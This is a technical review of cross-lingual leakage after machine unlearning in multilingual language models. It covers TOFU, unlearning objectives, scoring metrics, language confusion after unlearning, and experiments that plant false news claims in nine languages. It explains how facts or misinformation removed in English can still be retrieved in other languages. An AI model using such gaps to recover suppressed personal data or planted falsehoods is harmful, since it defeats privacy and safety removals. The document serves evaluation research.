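# Cross-lingual leakage after unlearning in multilingual language models

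## What unlearning removes, and how a fact can survive in another language

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. For large language models, this usually involves a short round of further training that makes particular answers less likely. Most unlearning work uses only English text, but the models handle dozens of languages, and one that no longer gives a person's birthplace in English may still give it in Turkish. Knowledge that can still be retrieved this way is called a cross-lingual leak.

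### Why developers remove facts after training

One motive for unlearning is privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their personal data. Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, interpret that right as covering data held inside a trained model, while Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, say only that developers may have to delete such data. Bronec and Helcl also cite copyright, because models can reproduce protected books word for word and rights holders have sued over it. Another target is hazardous knowledge, such as the troubleshooting help an amateur would need to make a biological weapon.

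The standard for successful unlearning depends on the reason for removing the information. Bronec and Helcl accept a trained refusal for hazardous knowledge, because a model can infer much of it from ordinary biology and chemistry, which nobody wants to delete. They doubt that a refusal is enough for personal data. A model that refuses to discuss a particular person must still recognise the name, and an attacker with the weights can look for the outputs that training suppressed.

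Deleting the offending text from the training data and retraining from scratch is the only remedy that works by definition, but doing this for every request is far too expensive. Bronec and Helcl expect that developers will still have to retrain occasionally and will use unlearning in between.

The standard definition of unlearning takes its target from retraining, even though retraining is impractical. The definition divides the training data into a forget set $F$, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set $R$, whose content it should keep. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the goal as a model that behaves like one trained on $R$ alone. This $R$-only model is the retrained reference. It may still answer some questions about $F$ correctly, by guessing or by inference, and a perfectly unlearned model would do so equally often.

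### TOFU, the benchmark that most experiments translate

Web-scale training text is so large that nobody can say for certain where a model learned a given real fact. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing the facts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all. A first batch of 50 authors was repetitive. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often contained "shadows" and "tides". Maini and colleagues therefore specified each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt, and seeded the titles with words from real books.

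An experimenter first fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on all 200 authors, then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. This gives forget sets of 40, 200 or 400 pairs, and the other authors form the retain set. Fine-tuning on so little text takes little compute, so the experimenter can also build the retrained reference by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the retained authors. Further questions about real authors and general world facts show how far any damage spreads. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried came close to the reference while leaving a usable model.

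Papers as recent as *ICCU* (2026) still use TOFU with the same three splits. For cross-lingual work, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues translated it into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). They kept the same authors in the forget set for every language. Bronec and Helcl mention that Farashah and colleagues made another version in nine languages besides English.

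### What the training objectives reward

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, written $\theta$, to make the right answer more probable. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

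$|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The sum runs only over these tokens, with the question as context. $L_F$ is the average loss on the forget set, and $L_R$ is the average loss on the retain set.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the forget set, by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -L_F.$$

Gradient ascent rewards the model for making the recorded answer less probable, and the reward has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show that even after an answer has become very improbable, each step still moves the weights by about as much as before, so the model drifts steadily from its starting point and eventually writes gibberish. Its resemblance to the retrained reference improves briefly, then collapses too.

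**Gradient difference** adds a term for the material worth keeping:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_F + L_R.$$

The model now earns a reward for losing the forget answers and another for still giving the retain answers. The first term stays unbounded.

**Negative preference optimization** (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, puts a floor under the forget term. Let $r_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the whole answer relative to a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood before unlearning. Then

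$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathrm{E}_F\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + r_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set and $\beta$ a positive constant. This rewards pushing the answer below its old probability, with less and less to gain the further it falls. Differentiating shows why: each example contributes its gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0. The brake can be soft. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become a thousand times less probable still receives about two thirds of the original push. The choice of frozen copy matters as well. Xiang and colleagues, in their NPO runs, used the model from before it had learned the invented authors at all, so the push is still at half its maximum when the answer has sunk to the level of a model that never saw it.

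**Training towards "I don't know"** gives the model something to say instead. Maini and colleagues simply swapped each forget answer for one of 100 phrasings of ignorance and minimised

$$L_{\text{IDK}} = L_{F \to \text{IDK}} + L_R,$$

which rewards the refusal directly and touches the true answer only indirectly. They had tried a real preference objective first and found it unstable. Xiang and colleagues did get one to work. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, with a refusal $y^+$ as the better and the true answer $y^-$ as the worse:

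$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{E}_F\!\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log r_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \beta \log r_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The objective improves as the gap between the refusal and the true answer widens, and removing the refusal term gives NPO. To preserve everything else the model had learned, Xiang and colleagues penalized changes in its predictions on the retain set and drew ten retain examples for every forget example.

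One of TOFU's invented authors is Carmen Montenegro. In the English pair, the question is what genre of books she predominantly writes in, and the recorded answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If each word is one token, gradient ascent lowers the probability of "Historical" after "in the genre of", the probability of "Fiction" after "Historical", and likewise for every earlier word. A Turkish speaker would ask "Carmen Montenegro ağırlıklı olarak hangi türde kitaplar yazıyor?" and expect the answer "tarihi kurgu". When the forget set is English, none of the formulas include the probability of "tarihi" after that question or the probability of a Turkish refusal. The English and Turkish versions share only the author's name, which already appears in the question.

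The Turkish answer may still become less likely, since the network computes both answers with the same weights and changing them for one can disturb the other. But that would be a side effect that the objective doesn't reward, and training can bring the English loss exactly to the experimenter's target without changing the Turkish answer. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) links the outcome to how much the two languages' versions of a fact overlap in the weights. Forgetting may carry over when they overlap heavily, while traces can remain when the overlap is partial.

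### Two routes into a second language

Whether the model has a Turkish answer to lose depends on how it learned the fact. It may have learned the fact from Turkish text, or it may have learned it only from English text and transferred it, so that it can answer a Turkish question without having seen the fact in Turkish.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tried to tell these apart in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text anyone can search. They tested it on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted, for each fact, the documents that contain both its subject and its object. They found that reading mattered most. Across languages, the logarithm of that count correlates at 0.93 with the chance of a correct answer, and in Russian the model was almost always right about facts with more than a thousand such documents.

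For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separates known from unknown facts, then looked at the correct answers that fell below it. There were 373 in Turkish and 7 in English. Most involve names, in relations with few possible answers, such as continents or religions. The model's internal activity for these questions resembles its activity for the English versions more closely than it does for equally rare facts that it got wrong. Liu and colleagues interpret this as limited carry-over from English.

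The Turkish number needs careful interpretation. The cutoff for a "rare" fact in Turkish is 3,068 documents, so such a fact may still have appeared in Turkish text hundreds of times, and the counts don't distinguish Turkish from other Latin-script languages when names are spelled alike. The answer to a question about continents is also easy to guess. Liu and colleagues say that establishing the conditions for each route would require controlled changes to the training text.

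Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed chosen facts, drawn from a set of 500. Under the strictest removal, the model failed to recall in Persian a large majority of the facts it could recall in English. Facts about Persian subjects, which are far rarer in the English text, hardly carried over. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an even more controlled design, which adds 2,048 invented facts to the pretraining text so that the number of exposures in each language is known exactly. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small models from scratch and found that facts transferred between languages only when the model had learned to represent the languages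 jointly.

Carry-over between languages is real but weak, at least for facts learned in pretraining. If the Turkish answer depends entirely on what the model learned from English, unlearning the English fact may also remove the Turkish one. But if the model also read the fact in Turkish, what it learned there may survive. Choi and colleagues illustrate the second case with *The Little Prince*, which a model may have memorised in several translations. Deleting the English text does not guarantee that the others are gone.

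### The question in testable form

An experiment on cross-lingual leaks therefore involves up to three choices of language. The experimenter trains the fact into the model in the teaching language, writes the forget set in the unlearning language, and asks questions afterwards in the query language. Xiang and colleagues vary all three independently. With five languages and one per role, this gives 125 combinations. Direction matters too, since *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting can pass more readily from one language to another than back. If the model learned the fact in pretraining, the experimenter can't choose the teaching language and usually has no record of which languages the model read the fact in.

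The question is then: after unlearning in language $s$, how much can a user still retrieve in language $t$, compared with the same model before unlearning and with a model that never learned the fact? Let $K_t$ be a model's score on the forget-set questions when someone asks them in $t$. The share of the knowledge that survives is

$$\frac{K_t(\text{unlearned in } s) - K_t(\text{retrained reference})}{K_t(\text{before unlearning}) - K_t(\text{retrained reference})}.$$

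Suppose a model scores 60 in Turkish before unlearning and 45 afterwards, and the reference scores 10. The model then retains 70 per cent of the knowledge it had in Turkish, even if its English score has dropped to the reference score.

Both comparisons are necessary. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.36 on TOFU's questions before it was trained on any of the authors and 0.98 after fine-tuning, on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Unlearning should therefore not aim for a score of zero. The score before unlearning matters because planted facts can carry over so weakly between languages. After Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on the authors in English, it scored 93 out of 100 on the forget-set questions in English and 10 on the same questions in Turkish, before any unlearning. A low Turkish score after unlearning would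 then be very weak evidence that unlearning had removed the facts.

Even the 10 understates what the model can retrieve. The same model gained 27 points when it was told to answer the Turkish questions in English. It could evidently retrieve facts from a Turkish question that it could not state in Turkish, and a test that accepts only Turkish answers would count those facts as absent.

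## How leaks between languages are measured

The measured size of a leak depends on which answers the experimenter counts as evidence that the model remembers. Common scores can give completely different results for the same answers, especially when the model replies in an unexpected language.

### What each score accepts

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, taught models about invented people with fixed answer sentences such as "This person works as a pilot." Four possible replies to a question about that person's job would score as follows:

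| Reply | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Right fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person works as a pilot. | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| She is a pilot. | 0 | 0.40 | yes |
| This person works as a doctor. | 0 | 0.83 | no |
| The correct sentence, in Chinese | 0 | 0.00 | yes |

Exact match gives a point only when the model's answer matches the recorded sentence word for word. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model knows the facts, but a zero is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a correct answer worded differently also scores zero.

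ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the reply and the recorded answer share in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the recorded answer, the length of the reply, or a combination of the two (the table uses the combination). When answers follow a fixed sentence pattern, most of the score comes from the words around the fact. After Hwang and colleagues unlearned English data from Llama 2, the model scored 0.36 by exact match on the English forget questions and 0.87 by ROUGE-L. The replies that failed exact match must therefore have averaged about 0.80 on ROUGE-L.

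ROUGE-L also depends on where a language puts spaces. In the Chinese results of Hwang and colleagues, it is practically identical to exact match, presumably because Chinese puts no spaces between words and the scorer treated each sentence as a single word. The Thai sentences have one space, just before the fact, and their scores are consistent with each wrong answer earning exactly half a point. An exact-match score of 0.64 goes with a ROUGE-L score of 0.82, and 0.50 goes with 0.75. Losing the same fact thus lowers a model's ROUGE-L score for that answer by a full point in Chinese, half a point in Thai and about a fifth of a point in English.

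Some experimenters compare meanings instead. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) convert the reply and the expected answer into vectors and measure the angle between them in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, which introduces the multilingual benchmark CLLPU. This sentence similarity works across languages, but it measures whether two answers are about similar things, and a wrong answer is usually about something similar to the right one. Shao and colleagues paired each fact to be forgotten with a fact of the same type about a related event, and the correct answers to the two questions already had a similarity of about 0.5.

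An entailment model is stricter. Given two sentences, it estimates the probability that the first implies the second ($P_E$), contradicts it ($P_C$) or does neither ($P_N$). Xiang and colleagues used a multilingual entailment model to score a reply $\hat y$ against the recorded answer $y$:

$$S = \frac{P_E(\hat y, y) + P_E(y, \hat y)}{2}\,\bigl(1 - P_C(\hat y, y)\bigr)\bigl(1 - P_N(\hat y, y)\bigr).$$

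The last two factors keep the score low for refusals and fluent inventions, which are common after unlearning. Uncertainty also lowers the score twice, because probability moved away from entailment reduces both the entailment factor and at least one of the last two. If the model assigns 0.90 to entailment in both directions, 0.08 to neither and 0.02 to contradiction, the score is 0.81. If it assigns 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the score is 0.26.

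Finally, a second language model can judge whether the reply contains the right fact. Xiang and colleagues had people check 50 replies in each of their five languages and compared the automatic scores with the human verdicts. The entailment model agreed with the raters 85 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the language. In the three languages where they also tested a GPT-5 judge and ROUGE-L, the judge agreed with the raters 94 to 96 per cent of the time and ROUGE-L 62 to 68 per cent.

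### Forget quality and what a p-value can show

TOFU's headline measure, forget quality, ignores written replies and uses probabilities. For each forget question $x$, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the right answer and a set $W$ of wrong answers in the same form. They then compute a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x)^{1/|w|}}{p(\tilde y \mid x)^{1/|\tilde y|}}.$$

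The exponents correct for length. A model that has learned the fact assigns the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones, so its $R$ is low, while a model that never learned it shows no such difference.

Each model gives one value of $R$ per question. Maini and colleagues use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's values with those of the retrained reference. For every possible threshold, the test compares the share of each model's values that fall below it, and $D$ is the largest difference between the two shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as $D$ if both sets of values came from the same distribution.

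A low p-value is evidence that the two models differ, but a high one means only that the test found no difference, and a test with few questions detects few differences. For example, a gap of 0.2 means that at some threshold the two models differ by 20 percentage points. With TOFU's smallest forget set of 40 questions, this gap gives a p-value of about 0.40, which looks like successful unlearning. With the largest set of 400 questions, the same gap gives about 0.0000002, even though the unlearning is equally good.

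If a model learned about the invented authors in English but never acquired that knowledge in Turkish, its Turkish truth ratios may already resemble the reference model's, so forget quality in Turkish would be high before any unlearning. The truth ratio does have one advantage over exact match. Because it divides one probability by another, it might still show a preference for the right English answer in a model that has begun to reply in Chinese.

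### When the model answers in another language

Language confusion occurs when a model answers in a different language from the question. Hwang and colleagues found that unlearning can cause this so often that ordinary scores become useless.

Hwang and colleagues generated 40 invented people, each with a name and seven attributes: gender, birthday, job, country of birth, religion, education and hobby. They wrote one question per attribute in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, for a total of 1,400 question-answer pairs. They fine-tuned two models on all the pairs: Llama 2 7B, which was pretrained mostly on English, and Qwen2-7B, which is much more multilingual. Both models then scored close to 1.0 on exact match and ROUGE-L. Next, the researchers unlearned a few of the people using only English data, with either gradient ascent or gradient difference. The two methods gave nearly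 the same results.

On the answers it was supposed to forget, Llama 2 had exact-match scores of 0.36 in English, 0.57 in German and 0.64 in the other three languages, so it forgot more in English than in the rest. Qwen2 scored 0.64 in Chinese and 0.00 in English, German, Korean and Russian. But it also scored between 0.00 and 0.01 in those four languages on the people it was supposed to remember, which suggested that the zeros came from some other problem, rather than from English unlearning removing the facts in almost every language.

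Qwen2 answered some questions in Chinese even though they were asked in other languages. When Hwang and colleagues asked it in German about Melanie Ball's education, it correctly replied in Chinese that this person had graduated from high school. When asked in Russian about Susan Ashley's hobby, it gave the right answer, kayaking, again in Chinese. To score such replies, they gave GPT-4o mini each reply and the required fact, and told it to accept the fact in any language. GPT-4o mini found the right fact in 50% of Qwen2's answers on the forget set, on average over the five languages, and in 92% of its answers on the retain set.

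The choice of score also changes how the two models compare. Averaged over languages, Llama 2 scores 0.57 on the forget questions by exact match and Qwen2 scores 0.13, so unlearning appears to work far better on Qwen2. The judge's scores are much closer, at 0.58 and 0.50. The two scores also disagree in English, where Qwen2 gets zero by exact match but the judge found the right fact in 43% of the same answers.

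To measure the switching itself, Hwang and colleagues proposed the N-Mix score. They cut a reply into all its overlapping fragments of $n$ consecutive units and run a language detector on each one. If $S_n$ is the set of fragments of length $n$, the score is

$$\text{N-Mix} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=3}^{6}\; \frac{100}{|S_n|}\,\bigl|\{s \in S_n : \text{language of } s \neq \text{language of the question}\}\bigr|.$$

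N-Mix leaves out single units and pairs because the language detector was unreliable on them. A reply wholly in the language of the question scores 0, and one wholly in another language scores 100. After English-only unlearning, the average was 79.14 for Qwen2 and 0.27 for Llama 2. Qwen2 scored 0 on Chinese questions, where a Chinese reply is normal, and between 95.71 and 100 in the other four languages. Weakening the forget term to a fifth of its strength changed little except in Korean, where N-Mix fell to between 66 and 69.

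N-Mix shows when exact match and ROUGE-L no longer work, but it doesn't measure whether a reply is true. A developer still needs a judge or an entailment model to find out what information the model retains.

### Why the model might switch

Hwang and colleagues hypothesise that the model switches language because doing so satisfies the gradient ascent objective. Training on an English forget set makes the recorded English words less probable. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so the probability those words lose goes to other words. In a model that represents an English word and its Chinese equivalent similarly, much of it may go to the Chinese word, which the objective does not penalise. Once the reply has begun in Chinese, it can continue in Chinese. Llama 2 has weaker links between languages, so the probability has to move to other English words, which are more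 likely to be wrong.

Hwang and colleagues tested this idea on a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a new dataset in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. After English-only unlearning, the model answered English questions almost entirely in Spanish, with an N-Mix score of 99.14. Spanish was the closest of the other four languages to English in Llama 3.1, as measured by the similarity of the model's internal activity across languages. Chinese was the closest to English in Qwen2 by the same measure. A control experiment also fits this idea. The researchers taught Qwen2 the profiles only in English, so it had not learned the answers in Chinese. When they then unlearned the profiles in English, N-Mix stayed near zero.

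The similarity evidence is weak because Llama 3.1's scores for Spanish and German are nearly equal, at 0.94 and 0.93, and the measurements come only from the first layer. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why Qwen2 stopped using German, Korean and Russian, since nothing in the English forget set should have trained it to avoid words in those languages. Llama 3.1 fits the hypothesis better, since its German score was only 9.36 and its Hindi and Thai scores were zero. Measuring the probability of the Chinese words before and after unlearning would test the hypothesis more directly.

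The dataset's fixed sentences probably made the side effects of unlearning worse. Everyone in the dataset shares the same seven answer frames, so an objective that makes "This person works as a" less probable for a forgotten person may make it less probable for everyone. That would explain why Qwen2 switched to Chinese for the people whose facts it was meant to retain. The effect could be weaker in natural text, which varies more.

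Hwang and colleagues also unlearned the same people in all five languages at once. N-Mix fell to 0.40 for Qwen2 and 0.49 for Llama 3.1, as the models went back to answering in the language of the question. For these runs they report only N-Mix, which does not measure forgetting, so it is unknown whether the answers were wrong.

### How many questions lie behind 0.50

Hwang and colleagues do not state the size of the forget set, but their scores indicate that it has 14 questions. The exact-match and judge scores on the forget questions include 0.21, 0.29, 0.36, 0.43, 0.50, 0.57, 0.64 and 0.71, which are the fractions from 3/14 to 10/14, rounded. Fourteen questions would cover two people with seven attributes each, and all the printed examples of forget questions concern either Melanie Ball or Susan Ashley. A forget set of 28 questions could produce the same values, but only if dozens of scores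 all came from even numbers of correct answers.

With 14 questions, one answer changes the score by about 0.07. Asking the same questions in five languages doesn't make 70 independent tests, since the facts are the same each time. An average over languages also doesn't show whether the same facts survive in every language, which two later metrics, KSS and KPS, address.

### The guessing floor

Some of the correct answers need no memory at all. The dataset has 2 genders, 3 religions, 3 levels of education, 10 countries, 20 jobs and 16 hobbies, and a birthday is practically impossible to guess. A model that knows the possible values and picks among them blindly would score, on average,

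$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{16} + 0\right) \approx 0.20.$$

Without a retrained reference, this floor can take the place of the reference's score in the formula for the share of knowledge left. If Qwen2 began at 1.00, its average of 0.50 means that $(0.50 - 0.20)/(1.00 - 0.20)$, or roughly 0.38, of the knowledge remains. The individual languages range widely around that figure:

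| Question language | Exact match | Judge | Right out of 14 | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.56 |
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 6 | 0.29 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 5 | 0.20 |

With so few questions, random guessing would get five or more right about one time in ten, so the Russian result alone would be poor evidence of a leak. The Korean result, nine right out of 14, is far better than guessing would be likely to produce, and exact match had recorded none of those nine answers.

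The guessing floor also helps interpret the English-only control. When Hwang and colleagues taught Qwen2 the profiles and then made it unlearn them, both only in English, its final exact-match score was 0.21, the score expected from guessing. The same answers scored 0.81 on ROUGE-L.

Blind guessing only approximates the floor, because a model that retains 38 profiles can favor common answers. The retrained reference measures the floor properly because it was trained on the same retain set and can favor the same answers. Shao and colleagues trained such a reference and found floors of 0.07 by exact match, 0.21 by ROUGE-L and 0.57 by sentence similarity. A similarity of 0.57 after unlearning therefore equals the score of a model never trained on the forgotten profiles, and does not show that more than half the knowledge survived.

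The share left can also be negative. A model that refuses every question scores 0, which gives a share of −0.25 when the floor is 0.20. The share is negative because the model has stopped guessing, not because it has forgotten more, and this makes it easy to distinguish from a model that never learned the facts.

### Low scores in weak languages

The formula fails when a model hardly knew the facts in the query language. If the score before unlearning is close to the floor, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the scores cause large errors in the result. When Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B about the TOFU authors in Chinese, it scored 4 out of 100 on the same questions in Turkish. After unlearning in Chinese, the Turkish score rose by 1 point, with a margin of error of 3 points. Even with a floor of zero, the share of knowledge left could be from 50 to 200 per cent.

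If a model's score in a language is already close to the floor before unlearning, a low score afterward doesn't show that unlearning worked in that language. This problem affects low-resource languages most, and those are also the languages where a developer would most want to look for leaks.

### Translation errors and personal names

Most multilingual tests are written in English and then machine-translated, and translation errors can look like forgetting. In the Spanish version of the profiles by Hwang and colleagues, "professor" and "teacher" both became "profesor", so a model could confuse the two jobs and still get full marks. In the Russian answers, the template for "This person was born in" uses the dictionary form of the country's name, although Russian requires a different ending for almost every country on the list. Exact match therefore gives a point to a model that has memorised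 the faulty sentence, but not to one that gives the right country in correct Russian.

A translation can also change the question. For example, Shao and colleagues note that a translator may render "which city" as "where", which makes a country an acceptable answer. To prevent this, they gave the translating model the English question and a structured record of the fact. The same model then translated each question back into English without seeing the original, and compared the two versions in a separate step. A model from another company reviewed every translation, and speakers of the nine target languages checked 2,000 that passed. The speakers found no errors, which puts the true error rate below about 0.15 per cent, provided they were strict.

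Xiang and colleagues argue that very close translations like theirs make languages comparable, but real documents about the same person seldom match sentence for sentence. The results therefore apply most directly to material that exists in parallel versions.

Researchers must also decide how to spell names in each language. Hwang and colleagues kept all names in Latin letters, even within Korean and Russian questions, so that the model would not mistake one person for several. Shao and colleagues let the translator respell names to follow each language's conventions. Keeping a name in Latin letters gives the model the same cue in every language, which may help it recall a fact it learned in another language but may also help forgetting spread between languages. However, a Russian user would normally write Melanie Ball in Cyrillic. If the model fails a question that uses the Cyrillic spelling,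 it may have forgotten her, or it may not have recognised the spelling.

### Judges that are better in some languages than others

Shao and colleagues did not use a language-model judge in their main comparison, because it may be stricter in one language than in another. In a smaller supplementary test, their judge gave the retrained reference 0.17 in English and an average of 0.13 in the other nine languages. The model before unlearning scored 0.82 in English and averaged 0.77 in the others. These gaps could reflect what the models know, how the judge scores each language, or both. The accuracy of the entailment model used by Xiang and colleagues may also vary by language. Human checkers agreed with it on 93 per cent of replies in Chinese and 85 per cent in Russian, but with 50 replies per language, each figure could be off by several points.

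The leak formula removes part of this problem. Suppose that in a given language the judge accepts a share $h$ of the right answers and a share $w$ of the wrong ones. A model that answers a share $K$ of the questions correctly then receives the score

$$w + (h - w)K.$$

Substituting this into the formula for the share left removes $w$ in the subtractions and cancels $h - w$ in the division. A judge that is strict in Korean and lenient in English therefore gives the right share in both, even though its raw scores are not comparable between them.

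The cancellation works only if $h$ and $w$ are the same for the reference and for the model before and after unlearning. Language confusion breaks that condition because the replies are in Korean before unlearning and in Chinese afterwards. A judge therefore needs to be tested on replies in a different language from the expected answer. Hwang and colleagues did this for $h$. Every pair they gave their judge was the same sentence in two languages, and it seldom missed a match. The evidence for $w$ is indirect. On Llama 2, which did not switch languages, the judge's scores on the forget questions equalled the exact-match scores in four languages and were one answer higher in English. This does not show how often the judge accepts a wrong answer in Chinese to a question in Korean.

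## Experiments on facts taught in one language

If a model learned a fact from text in only one language, any knowledge of the fact that it shows in other languages must have transferred from that language. Experimenters can set this up by teaching the model the fact themselves. They can then apply unlearning in the original language or another one, and check whether the model forgets the fact in every language where it could recall it.

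### False news planted in nine languages

In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) started with summaries of 100 real news stories and made a false version of each by inserting a false claim. One story is about an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The false version adds that, according to a leaked report, some of the works contain hidden messages meant to manipulate visitors. OpenAI's GPT-4o expanded each true summary into 100 articles and each false one into 20, varying their style and order, for 12,000 articles in all.

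A translation model then put the false articles into four languages with plenty of training text (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four with little (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian). The true articles stayed in English. This setup simulates a case where a developer's filters catch false stories in English but miss them in other languages.

Lu and Koehn trained nine copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B on the true articles plus the false ones, with the false articles in a different language for each copy. They trained a tenth copy on the true articles alone. They then trained all ten to answer questions, using 1,000 English question-answer pairs about the true stories. Finally, they asked every model 100 questions about the false claims, in all nine languages, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply contained the claim. People checked a sample of ten replies for each combination of model and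 query language, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from GPT-4's.

The questions suggest a scandal. For example, the one about the museum asks what controversial discovery was made about the artworks. Even so, the tenth model almost never produced the planted claim, so the rate at which a model would guess it by chance is close to zero. The share of false answers that remains after unlearning can therefore be used directly as the share of knowledge left.

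Before unlearning, the claims had spread widely. The models gave at least 60 false answers out of 100 when asked in the teaching language. The count was often above 40 when the teaching and query languages both had plenty of training text, and typically still above 20 when either had little. Claims planted in English spread furthest. The results for claims taught in Hausa are unclear. Lu and Koehn count 82 false answers to questions in Hausa and at most 11 in any other language, but they also give 20 as the minimum for questions in English, whatever the teaching language.

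The true articles probably helped the claims spread. A model trained on the Armenian claim about the museum's scandal was also trained on English text about the same exhibition, in 100 versions, so it could connect the claim to an event it had learned about in English. An invented person who appears only in the Armenian training text has no such connection.

### What English-only unlearning left behind

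Lu and Koehn used gradient difference to unlearn the claims. They had GPT-4o write new articles for the forget and retain sets, using a different prompt. The new false articles repeat the claims in different wording. Their average similarity in meaning to the original false articles was 0.28, compared with 0.86 among the original articles. A model therefore could not pass by forgetting only the sentences it had memorised. Training stopped early if the quality of a model's answers about the true stories fell by more than 20 per cent.

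When the claims had been planted in English, English unlearning removed 94 per cent of the false answers in every query language. When they had been planted in another language, the results depended heavily on the language of the forget set:

| Forget set | Asked in English | Asked in the teaching language | Asked in other high-resource languages | Asked in other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
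| English | 90% fewer | 55% fewer, then no further fall | 63% fewer | small falls, some rises |
| Teaching language | 11% more | 97% fewer | little change | 84% fewer |
| Half English, half teaching language | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | nearly all gone |

A developer who unlearned and tested in English would thus see nine in ten false answers disappear, while nearly half survived in the language in which the claims were taught. False answers in that language fell early in the run and then levelled off, so more training didn't help.

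The 84 per cent in the second row is probably too flattering. Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and tested its general ability with translated maths and science questions. English-only unlearning did moderate damage, and unlearning in the teaching language did a great deal:

| Test language | Before unlearning | Half and half | English forget set | Teaching-language forget set |
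|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| Chinese | 77% | 75% | 67% | 30% |
| Urdu | 64% | 63% | 43% | 26% |
| Hausa | 30% | 30% | 27% | 7% |

A model that can barely work in Hausa will give fewer false answers in Hausa, whether or not it has forgotten anything. The experiment's design may have encouraged this general decline in Hausa. Lu and Koehn describe translating only the forget set, which suggests that the retain articles stayed in English. With a Hausa forget set, the objective would then have rewarded poor predictions of Hausa text and good predictions of English text, and a model could have satisfied both terms by getting worse at Hausa overall.

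The result with the half-and-half forget set is more convincing because the false answers disappeared while the test scores hardly changed. Lu and Koehn believe that mixing languages makes the model forget the meaning of the claims rather than the general properties of a language. The English half would make it harder for unlearning to succeed by damaging a whole language, since the model had to forget the false English articles and keep the true ones. However, the test scores come from a repeat of the experiment on a different version of the model, so they are only indirect evidence about the models whose false answers Lu and Koehn counted.

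### Where the surviving answers came from

Lu and Koehn looked for an explanation in the language of the replies before unlearning. When they asked about the true stories in a high-resource language, 89 per cent of replies contained English and 3 per cent contained the language in which the false claims had been taught (the teaching language). In low-resource languages, the figures were 63 and 19 per cent. (A reply can contain several languages.) The teaching language appeared more often in replies to questions about the false claims. It was in 30 per cent of these replies even when the question was in a high-resource language, and Lu and Koehn report that it often appeared when the question was in a low-resource language too.

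They conclude that the model answers a question in French or Russian from knowledge it shares with English, while a question in Urdu tends to make it recall the text in the form it was trained on. Unlearning in English would then help with questions in languages like French and Russian, and unlearning in the teaching language would help with questions in languages like Urdu. The results fit this explanation, but they come from comparing two groups of four languages each, and part of the apparent benefit of unlearning in the teaching language may come from the damage described above.

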